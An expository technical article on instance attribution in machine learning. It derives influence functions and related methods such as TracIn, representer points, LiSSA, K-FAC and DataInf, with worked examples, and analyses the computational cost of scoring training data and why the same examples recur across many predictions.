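# Instance attribution: its computational cost, and why the same training examples recur across many predictions

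## What instance attribution computes

Instance attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by identifying examples in its training data. For a given prediction, a method scores every training example, and the highest-scoring examples serve as the explanation. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians wanted to know which data points were affecting their regression lines. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the same mathematics to modern models.

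In one case, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Before training, they deleted 20 of the 24 young children from the records, so that three of the four who remained were readmission cases. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. Its coefficients did not make the cause clear, since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang scored all of the roughly 20,000 training patients for one misclassified child, the four children left in the records had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next patients in the ranking.

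### Parameters, loss, gradient and Hessian

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small regression has a handful and a large language model has billions. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small.

The gradient of an example's loss is the vector of its derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so a training step on the example moves the parameters the opposite way. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe its curvature. The higher the curvature in a direction, the less the parameters can move that way before the average loss rises much.

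The loss of example $z$ at parameters $\theta$ is $L(z,\theta)$, and the average loss over the $n$ training examples is $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. The trained parameters are $\hat\theta$. The query $q$ is the single prediction to explain, consisting of an input and an answer. The answer can be incorrect, so a user can also ask which examples pushed the model towards a mistake.

### The leave-one-out effect

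The question behind most attribution scores is counterfactual: how would this prediction differ had one training example been absent? The direct way to find out is to delete the example $z$, train again to get new parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$, and compare the query's loss before and after. The difference is the leave-one-out effect:

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta).$$

A positive attribution score means that the query's loss goes up when $z$ is removed from the training set, so training on $z$ helped with the query by lowering its loss. A negative score means that training on $z$ hurt.

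In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call leave-one-out influence the simplest and oldest measure of influence. It works for any kind of model, and a layperson can understand it. But it requires one full training run per training example, and because training involves chance, the effect should strictly be averaged over repeated runs. Researchers therefore try to estimate it from the one model that already exists.

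### The influence function

The influence function is such an estimate. Its derivation replaces deletion, which is all or nothing, with a small change in how much one example counts. Give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

With $\epsilon=0$ this is the original model. Every example has weight $1/n$ in $R$, so $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels the weight of $z$ and amounts to deleting it. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, and this holds for each small $\epsilon$:

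$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The first term becomes the Hessian $H$ times the rate at which the parameters move, and all that survives of the second is the gradient of $z$:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

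Deletion is a step of $-1/n$ in $\epsilon$. Multiplying the rate by that step gives the approximate change in the parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The chain rule then turns a change in parameters into a change in the query's loss:

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

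The right-hand side is the influence function. Many papers drop the factor $1/n$ because it is the same for every training example and doesn't affect the ranking. The loss is the usual target, but Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, write the last step for an arbitrary function of the parameters.

The formula's rightmost factor, the gradient of $z$, is the pull that the example had on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in flat directions, where moving the parameters barely changes the loss on the other training examples. The query's gradient converts the shift into a change in the query's loss.

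The sign of the formula differs between papers. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to $z$, which puts a minus sign in front. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) use the positive sign, as in the formula above.

The derivation holds only if $\hat\theta$ is a minimum, the loss has second derivatives, and the average loss curves upward in every direction around $\hat\theta$ (otherwise $H$ may have no inverse, or one that does not describe a minimum). Neural networks usually don't meet these conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the networks' loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions and that developers rarely train the networks to convergence. The common fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ so that the inverse exists.

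Koh and Liang compared the estimate with the effect of actually deleting training images. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely across the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, with 2,616 parameters and a damped Hessian, the correlation over the top 100 images was still 0.86. However, they did not retrain this network from scratch. They deleted an image and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The resulting change in loss is easier to predict than the change from full retraining, and arguably a different quantity.

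In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) treat continued training as the right standard for attribution when only the finished model is available. They interpret the influence function as a measure of how sensitive that model is to an example, rather than of how much the example contributed during training. Their derivation does not assume convexity or convergence. This interpretation seems safer for deep networks, because Hammoudeh and Lowd list the difference between continuing from trained parameters and retraining from scratch among the most important reasons why influence functions fail to match the leave-one-out effect in such networks.

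### A calculation by hand

For example, a model might have a single parameter $\theta$, which it predicts for every input, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$ on an example $z$. If it is trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best $\theta$ is their mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on an example is $\theta-z$, and the Hessian is 1.

If the query is the value 6, its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(6-4)^2=2$. Without the 10, the mean falls to 2 and the query's loss rises to $\frac{1}{2}(6-2)^2=8$, so the leave-one-out effect of the 10 is $+6$. The influence estimate is the query's gradient, $4-6=-2$, times the training example's gradient, $4-10=-6$, divided by four, which gives $+3$.

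| Training example | Mean without it | Leave-one-out effect | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −1.11 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 4.33 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | +6.00 | +3.00 |

The estimate ranks the four examples correctly but gives only half of the largest effect, 3 instead of 6. It matches exactly for the 1 only because two errors happen to cancel. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the influence function as replacing one finite step with two first-order approximations, and their errors can be separated here. The formula predicts that the mean falls by 1.5 when it actually falls by 2. Correcting that alone raises the estimate from 3 to 4. The remaining error of 2 comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line when it is a parabola.

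Both errors shrink as the training set grows. In this model the predicted shift in the mean is too small by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, which hardly matters with a thousand examples. The error becomes significant again when a large group is deleted at once, because the estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, and the real effect of deleting them together may not equal that sum.

### Gradient dot products, TracIn and representer points

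Leaving out the Hessian gives the gradient dot product, $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. One step of gradient descent on $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, and so changes the query's loss by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$. A positive dot product thus means that a step on $z$ would lower the query's loss, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The dot product ignores the resistance of the other examples. When Koh and Liang dropped the inverse Hessian from a classifier of 1s and 7s, every training image with the query's label was scored as helpful and every image of the other digit as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With the Hessian in place, many images with the query's label were scored as harmful. However, when Wei and colleagues compared scores against continued training, first-order scores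 like this one were sometimes very good for short amounts of further training and then decayed, while influence functions were steadier but never reached the same peak.

TracIn is a sum of such dot products over the course of training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an ideal version for training that uses one example per step: add up the drop in the query's loss at every step that used $z$. Summed over all training examples, these drops equal the total fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. The ideal version is impractical, because it requires knowing the query while training is under way. The practical one, TracInCP, uses parameters $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$ saved at $k$ checkpoints, with step sizes $\eta_i$:

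$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i}).$$

This needs neither a Hessian nor a converged model. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order approximation and the actual change in loss at individual steps. TracIn measures what an example did during training, which can differ sharply from the effect of removing it. If the training set contains two copies of an image, deleting either one may change nothing, so each can have a leave-one-out effect near zero even though together they matter. TracInCP credits both. The derivation fits plain gradient descent, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that momentum or an adaptive method such as Adam would require substantial changes to the formula.

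Representer points come from a different piece of mathematics. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, treat everything below a network's last layer as a fixed converter from input to a feature vector $f$. If the training objective includes a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of the last layer's weights, and the gradient with respect to those weights is zero, then the network's output for the query, before the final activation, is exactly

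$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\, f_i^{\top}f_q,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial \Phi(z_i)},$$

where $\Phi(z_i)$ is the output for training example $i$. Each term is one example's share: a weight that belongs to the training example alone, times the similarity of its features to the query's. A positive term raises the score of the class in question and a negative term lowers it, so the sign concerns the output and not the loss. In one of Yeh and colleagues' cases a model mistook an antelope for a deer, and the most negative terms came from training images that showed antelopes beside other animals and carried the other animal's label. The sum is exact, but it is a decomposition of the existing model and not a forecast. Deleting an example and retraining would change the remaining weights as well. The method also misses whatever happens in the layers below the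 last.

### The score matrix

All of these methods fill the same kind of table. The score matrix has one row for each query and one column for each training example, and each entry is an attribution score. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use the same object, apart from the sign, under the name influence matrix. The explanation for a query is its top-k set, the $k$ training examples with the highest scores in that row. For the one-parameter model above, the influence estimates for four queries are:

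| Query | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −1.50 |
| 5 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | +1.50 |
| 6 | −1.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 | +3.00 |
| 8 | −3.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 | +6.00 |

Instance attribution requires filling this table, which takes a lot of computation when the table has millions of columns and each entry involves gradients with billions of components. The most faithful methods need a lot of computation for each row. One of them, MAGIC, differentiates a query's loss backward through the entire training run. It needs a separate backward pass for every query, and each pass takes an amount of computation comparable to training the model again.

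Overlap means that the same columns rank highest in many rows. In the small table, the 10 is the top example for three of the four queries and has the largest score in absolute value for all four. The table is an extreme case because the model has only one parameter, which makes every row a multiple of every other. But real networks show the pattern too. Barshan and colleagues observed that influence functions trace the predictions for many different inputs back to the same small set of training examples, often outliers or mislabelled ones. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, representer points can give all queries from one class nearly the same top-k ranking.

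## What makes attribution expensive

Computing a score matrix for a large network has several computational costs, which grow with different quantities. In the table below, $n$ is the number of training examples, $p$ the number of parameters, $m$ the number of queries and $T$ the average length of a training example in tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The first three rows follow Hammoudeh and Lowd's analysis.

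| Item | Amount | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out effects | $n+1$ training runs | Once, then $n$ forward passes per query |
| Full Hessian and its inverse | $p^2$ entries, time of order $np^2+p^3$ | Once per model |
| Inverse Hessian times one query's gradient, by an iterative method | Time of order $np$ | Every query |
| Gradients of all training examples | About $6pnT$ operations | Once with storage, otherwise for every batch of queries |
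| Storage of those gradients | $np$ numbers | Written once, read for every batch of queries |
| Scores | About $2p$ operations per cell, $2pmn$ in all | Every query |

### Retraining

Computing exact leave-one-out scores for $n$ training examples takes $n+1$ times as much compute as training the model once. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a single training run took 790 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor, here Nvidia's GH200) for a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 GPU-hours for one with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At 790 GPU-hours per run, leave-one-out scores for a million training examples would take 790 million GPU-hours, or about 90,000 years on one GPU.

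The retraining would only have to be done once, though. Anyone who keeps all the models can compute attributions for a new query by running the query through each of them. For this reason, Hammoudeh and Lowd think retraining may even be faster than influence functions when there are many queries. Storing the models would take $np$ numbers, or 3.4 petabytes in this example at two bytes per number.

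Randomness in training further increases the computation required. Estimating one leave-one-out effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes a number of runs proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. To check their method against measured effects, Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, removed 50 examples one at a time from a training set of 1,024 and repeated each removal with 50 random seeds. They needed 2,500 training runs of GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, to estimate 50 columns of the matrix.

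Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a variant that needs less compute, which trains $K$ models on random subsets of the data. An example's score is the query's average loss under the models trained without that example, minus its average loss under the models trained with it. Each model contributes to every example's score, so $K$ can be far smaller than $n$. But $K$ training runs are still a lot when each one takes thousands of GPU-hours.

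### The Hessian

The Hessian in the influence function has one entry for each pair of parameters. For a model with $p=1.1\times10^8$ parameters, about the size of the 2018 language model BERT, that is $p^2\approx1.2\times10^{16}$ entries. At four bytes each, they take up 48 petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 340,000 Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs with 141 GB each. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but that would still fill about 170,000 GPUs. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $p^3\approx1.3\times10^{24}$ operations, or roughly a century on one GPU at the speeds that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports.

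In practice, nobody forms this matrix for a large network. The influence function only needs the inverse Hessian multiplied by a gradient, and an iterative algorithm can estimate that product without the full matrix. Because $H^{-1}$ sits between the query's gradient and the training example's gradient, it can be multiplied by either one first. Koh and Liang start with the query's gradient, which takes one such calculation per query instead of one per training example, because there are usually far fewer queries. The calculation must still be repeated for each new query, and Hammoudeh and Lowd cite running times of several hours for a single one.

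### One gradient per training example

Gradient dot products avoid the Hessian but still need the gradient of every training example. For each token, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. For a model with $p$ parameters, the gradients of $n$ examples of $T$ tokens each therefore take about $6pnT$ operations, the same as one training pass over the corpus. The formula gives $9\times10^{21}$ operations for the run with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. At the reported 415 trillion operations per second per GPU, that comes to 6,000 GPU-hours, close to the actual 6,300.

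In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter model to its whole pretraining corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. By the same arithmetic, computing one gradient per passage takes $7.7\times10^{21}$ operations, or about 5,000 GPU-hours. TracInCP would need new gradients at every checkpoint, so ten checkpoints would take about 50,000 GPU-hours.

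Chang and colleagues trained their model on the corpus twice, so a single pass for attribution adds about half as much computation as pretraining took. The proportion can be higher for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. According to *Traceprop* (2026), preparing for attribution takes one or two extra passes over the training set and often requires more computation than the fine-tuning did. It proposes capturing each example's gradient during training, when the computer already calculates it and would otherwise discard it. However, each captured gradient reflects the model at that training step rather than the finished model.

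### Storing the gradients

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of one training example takes up 16 GB at two bytes per number, even though the passages in Chang and colleagues' corpus average only about 440 tokens. Full gradients for all 365 million passages would take up 5.8 exabytes. Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the compressed gradients still took up 87 terabytes.

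Reading the gradients back also takes time. When Li and colleagues used compressed, stored gradients to score a batch of queries on GPT2-small, loading the gradients took 96% of the 211 seconds. That is about 3 GB per second. At that rate, reading 5.8 exabytes once would take about 60 years.

The alternative is to store nothing and recompute the training gradients for each batch of queries. Li and colleagues found that EK-FAC, a method of this kind, took 20 hours for 487 queries on the same small model, but its scores predicted the results of retraining better than scores from compressed gradients did.

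### One product per cell

Each cell of the matrix is a dot product between two vectors of length $p$, which takes about $2p$ operations. Dividing the cost of all the products by the cost of all the training gradients gives

$$\frac{2pmn}{6pnT}=\frac{m}{3T}.$$

With full gradients, the ratio of the computation for the products to that for the gradients doesn't depend on the size of the model or the corpus. The products take more computation once the number of queries exceeds three times the average length of a training example in tokens. For passages of 440 tokens, this happens at about 1,300 queries. Chang and colleagues had 5,415 queries, so without compression the products would have taken about four times as much computation as the gradients.

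Some of this computation can be avoided without approximation. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the gradient of a linear layer is a sum with one term per token, each the product of two short vectors. A program can keep the short vectors and compare two examples token by token, which takes on the order of $T^2(N_i+N_o)$ operations for examples of $T$ tokens and a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs. Alternatively, it can multiply the vectors out into a full gradient, which takes on the order of $TN_iN_o$ operations per example, and each comparison then takes only $N_iN_o$.

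For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and examples of 512 tokens, the token-by-token comparison takes 2.1 billion operations per pair. Multiplying out the short vectors first takes 8.6 billion operations for each example, then 17 million per pair. The token-by-token comparison therefore takes fewer operations for a single pair, but multiplying out takes fewer for a block as small as nine queries and nine training examples.

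### What recent projects spent

Capabilibara, a project that looked for the parts of a pretraining corpus that support social and scientific reasoning, has the largest published compute budget from 2025 and 2026. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, put the total at about 37,000 H200 GPU-hours, with time on other GPUs converted to H200 time. The project's web page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists all of it under "Attribution Compute", but the training gradients took only about 20,000 hours. Sorting the corpus by topic and format took another 8,000, and experiments that tested the attributions by making the model unlearn selected documents took 6,000. The query gradients took 20 hours.

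The table compares the gradient costs with those from two other studies. Li and colleagues attributed the answers of two language models to their fine-tuning data, and *Concept-TRAK* (2025) attributes concepts in an image generator's output.

| Work | Model | Training examples | One-time gradient cost | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matlin and colleagues | OLMo3-7B | 5.7 million documents | 20,000 GPU-hours (H100 and H200) | CPU time only |
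| Li and colleagues | OLMo3-7B | 2.2 million | 68 to 72 hours on one H200 | 36 to 782 seconds per 1,000 queries |
| Li and colleagues | Apertus-70B | 3.8 million | 180 to 200 hours on two H200s | 223 to 1,088 seconds per 1,000 queries |
| *Concept-TRAK* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100,000 images | 16 to 32 H100 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 minutes per query |

The first two rows concern models of the same size, yet Matlin and colleagues used about 13 seconds of GPU time per document and Li and colleagues about a tenth of a second. Li and colleagues cut every example off at 1,024 tokens, so the formula $6pnT$ gives at most 63 hours for their run, close to what they measured. For Matlin and colleagues' 10.5 billion tokens it gives about 300 hours, whereas they used 20,000. They computed in 32-bit precision and in small batches, both of which slow a GPU down, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.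 The formula is best read as a lower limit that real projects can exceed by a wide margin.

The 5.7 million documents were a small sample of the corpus, which has 1.26 billion documents after deduplication. At the same rate per document, computing gradients for the whole corpus would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours.

Attribution can take a lot of compute even on small models when a study has to compare methods or retrain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports spending 2,426 GPU-hours comparing attribution methods on a model with 130 million parameters, a third of them on EK-FAC and two related methods. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces individual components of a model to training data, used about 800 hours on A100s, an older type of GPU. It mostly limited its retraining checks to models with at most 160 million parameters because of the compute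 required. By contrast, Liu and colleagues ran three attribution methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using only four H200s, but they were measuring speed and scored just 512 training sequences.

### Few queries, little visible overlap

A study that computes attribution scores for only one query cannot show whether the same training examples recur across queries. Timing tests often use only one. For example, *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, uses a single query to measure how four methods slow down on larger training sets.

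Computing attributions for only a handful of queries can easily miss training examples that recur. Suppose one training example belongs to the top-k sets of 2% of all queries. The chance that it appears at least twice in a random sample of 20 queries is only 6%, while in a sample of 500 it would appear ten times on average. Chang and colleagues note that earlier work on pretraining data for models with billions of parameters covered fewer than 100 predictions and searched only a small part of the corpus.

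Leaving out columns also hides overlap. Matlin and colleagues scored one document in 220. A sample that sparse will miss most of the individual documents that recur, although it may still show that documents of a certain kind do. Some earlier studies scored only training examples that shared words with the query, so an example that would have ranked highly for many unrelated queries received no score for most of them. Chang and colleagues avoided this by scoring all 365 million passages for each of their queries.

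Averaging has a similar effect. Matlin and colleagues averaged the query gradients within each benchmark before scoring, so the thousands of questions in their four main benchmarks became four rows. This suited their goal of comparing whole benchmarks. But a document that scores 1 on each of ten questions gets the same average as one that scores 10 on a single question and 0 on the other nine, even though only the first is a case of overlap.

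The number of rows a study can compute depends mostly on which computations it must repeat for each batch of queries. Li and colleagues write the total time for $K$ batches as $P+KL$, where $P$ is the preparation time and $L$ the time per batch. On GPT2-small, EK-FAC took 7 hours to prepare and 20 hours per batch of 487 queries, so ten batches would take 207 hours. With stored, compressed gradients, the same ten batches would take 72 minutes, including 37 minutes of preparation. A study with enough queries to measure overlap in a large model will therefore usually use compressed gradients, which may give a different overlap than full gradients would.

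## Approximating the Hessian and using fewer parameters

The influence function uses the inverse Hessian only in its product with the query's gradient, $H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$. This product is a vector with one number per parameter, so for a model the size of BERT it takes up only 440 MB.

The product of the Hessian $H$ and a vector $v$ is the rate at which the gradient of the average loss changes when the parameters move in the direction $v$. A program can compute $Hv$ without writing down $H$, using only a few times the computation needed for a gradient. Multiplying $v$ by the inverse is harder, because finding $x=H^{-1}v$ means solving the equations $Hx=v$, which have as many unknowns as the model has parameters.

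Most methods first replace the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write the Hessian as

$$H=G+R,\qquad G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^{\top}H^{(u)}_iJ_i,$$

where $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H^{(u)}_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It treats the network as linear in its parameters, and $R$ is the curvature that this leaves out. $R$ is small once the model fits every training example closely. With the usual losses $G$ has no downward-curving directions, so $G+\lambda I$ has an inverse for any positive damping $\lambda$.

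Damping also changes what the score means. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) interprets the damped score as describing how the parameters would move if the example got extra weight while a penalty kept the model's predictions and parameters close to their current values. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty on moving the parameters. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the score reduces to plain gradient similarity (*Steering by Influence*, 2026), so a heavily damped influence function may be little more than a gradient dot product.

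### LiSSA

Koh and Liang solved the equations with LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. It rests on the geometric series $1/a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, which also works for matrices. Starting from $r_0=v$, LiSSA repeats the step

$$r_j=v+\bigl(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\bigr)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch of training examples. When $r$ settles, it equals $\alpha^{-1}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives the answer. The scale $\alpha$ must be below $1/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Otherwise the series may grow instead of converging.

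LiSSA stores only a few vectors the size of the model, but each step takes at least as much computation as computing a gradient. Grosse and colleagues say that accurate results often require thousands of steps per query.

It takes so many steps because a single $\alpha$ has to work for all directions. Suppose the largest curvature is 50 and $\alpha=0.01$, and ignore damping. After 1,000 steps, LiSSA has essentially finished in a direction with curvature 1, but has reached less than 10% of the correct value in a direction with curvature 0.01. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after $J$ steps has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. In this example that is 0.1, ten times the curvature of the slow direction. A user who stops early therefore gets a more heavily damped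 score than the chosen $\lambda$ suggests, and may not notice.

The scale is also hard to choose. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets, and attribution quality was very sensitive to the scale.

### Arnoldi projection

The Arnoldi method does its Hessian multiplications once per model instead of once per query. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the Hessian and uses the results to find the $r$ directions with the largest curvature, called the leading eigenvectors. In those coordinates the Hessian is diagonal, so inverting it takes $r$ divisions, and every gradient shrinks to $r$ numbers. Storing the eigenvectors takes $rp$ numbers, or 44 GB for 100 eigenvectors and 110 million parameters.

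The projection deletes all other directions. These are the ones with low curvature, to which the inverse Hessian gives the most weight.

Wang and colleagues measured the damage from such a projection with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), now the usual test of attribution scores. The tester retrains the model on many random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and records the query's loss or a similar quantity each time. The attribution method predicts each result by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results, so a score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation. On two small image classifiers, Wang and colleagues kept only the directions with curvature above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$. The LDS was much lower at high thresholds, when only the high-curvature directions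 remained. They found the directions with EK-FAC rather than Arnoldi, but the objection applies to any method that keeps only the leading eigenvectors.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) assumes a structure for $G$ that makes it easy to invert. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block of $G$ per layer, and then factorises each block.

Consider a layer that multiplies $M$ inputs $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $P$ outputs $s=Wa$. The gradient for the weights is $\mathcal{D}s\,a^{\top}$, where $\mathcal{D}s$ is the gradient for the outputs. Written out as one long vector, this is the Kronecker product $a\otimes\mathcal{D}s$, which contains every entry of $a$ times every entry of $\mathcal{D}s$. The layer's block is the average of this vector times its own transpose:

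$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\bigl[aa^{\top}\otimes \mathcal{D}s\,\mathcal{D}s^{\top}\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[aa^{\top}\bigr]\otimes\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{D}s\,\mathcal{D}s^{\top}\bigr]=A\otimes S.$$

For a language model, the average equals the Gauss-Newton block if the gradients use labels drawn from the model's predictions instead of the true labels. The approximation replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is correct only if the inputs are independent of the output gradients. The inverse of this approximation is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. If $V$ is the layer's part of the query's gradient, arranged as a matrix of the same shape as $W$, multiplying it by the inverse gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

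A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full block has $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries and takes up 1.1 petabytes. $A$ and $S$ together have 33.6 million entries and take up 134 MB, less than one eight-millionth as much. Inverting them takes on the order of $10^{11}$ operations instead of $10^{21}$, and the same inverses can be used for all queries.

The independence assumption can make K-FAC's curvature estimate badly wrong. Suppose a weight's input is 1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, and its output gradient is 2 when the input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The true curvature is the average of $a^2(\mathcal{D}s)^2$, which is 2. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of $a^2$ (0.5) by the average of $(\mathcal{D}s)^2$ (2) and gets 1. Without damping, the inverse is then twice as large as it should be.

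EK-FAC partly corrects such errors. It keeps K-FAC's directions, the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$, and measures the average squared gradient along each one. This requires another pass over the data and one more number per weight, 16.8 million in this example. It doesn't correct errors in the directions themselves.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to large language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It is still slow on modest hardware. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring 100,000 documents for one prompt took about an hour on 16 V100s (data-centre GPUs from 2017) for a model with 1 billion parameters. Anders and colleagues limited themselves to 100 prompts, which took about 18 days for all their models.

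### DataInf

DataInf is meant for models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, start from a version of the curvature matrix built from the training gradients $g_i$, the average of $g_ig_i^{\top}$. They then swap two operations. Instead of inverting the average, they average the inverses:

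$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\bigl(g_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Bigl(I-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{g_ig_i^{\top}}{\lambda+g_i^{\top}g_i}\Bigr).$$

The last step is exact, by a standard identity called the Sherman-Morrison formula. No iteration or matrix inversion remains. With the query's gradient $v$, the score of training example $k$ in one layer is

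$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Bigl(v^{\top}g_k-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{(v^{\top}g_i)(g_i^{\top}g_k)}{\lambda+g_i^{\top}g_i}\Bigr),$$

which is the gradient dot product minus a correction for what the query and the example both share with the rest of the training set.

The swap can be a poor approximation in large layers. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on its error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in the layer. In the formula, the fractions by which the correction shrinks different directions add up to less than 1 over the whole layer. The correction can therefore shrink at most one direction by more than half, while the true inverse may shrink thousands by that much.

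Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with the exact damped formula on the 2019 language model RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned with adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4 on four classification tasks. DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact scores than those from LiSSA or the gradient dot product, but the correlation generally fell as the rank rose. However, they ran LiSSA for only 10 steps, and the comparison measures how well DataInf reproduces the formula, not how well it predicts the effect of retraining.

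### Leaving out the Hessian

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives the gradient dot product, which takes no preparation and no extra memory but ignores curvature. A poor approximation of the Hessian can give nearly the same result. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) estimated the curvature of a vision-language model from the gradients of a sample of examples. Multiplying the query's gradient by the damped inverse left its direction almost unchanged, with an alignment of 0.987. The sampled gradients were nearly perpendicular to one another, and doubling the sample multiplied the share of the query's gradient that it covered by only about 1.3. In directions that the sample doesn't cover, the estimated curvature is zero, so the inverse only divides by $\lambda$.

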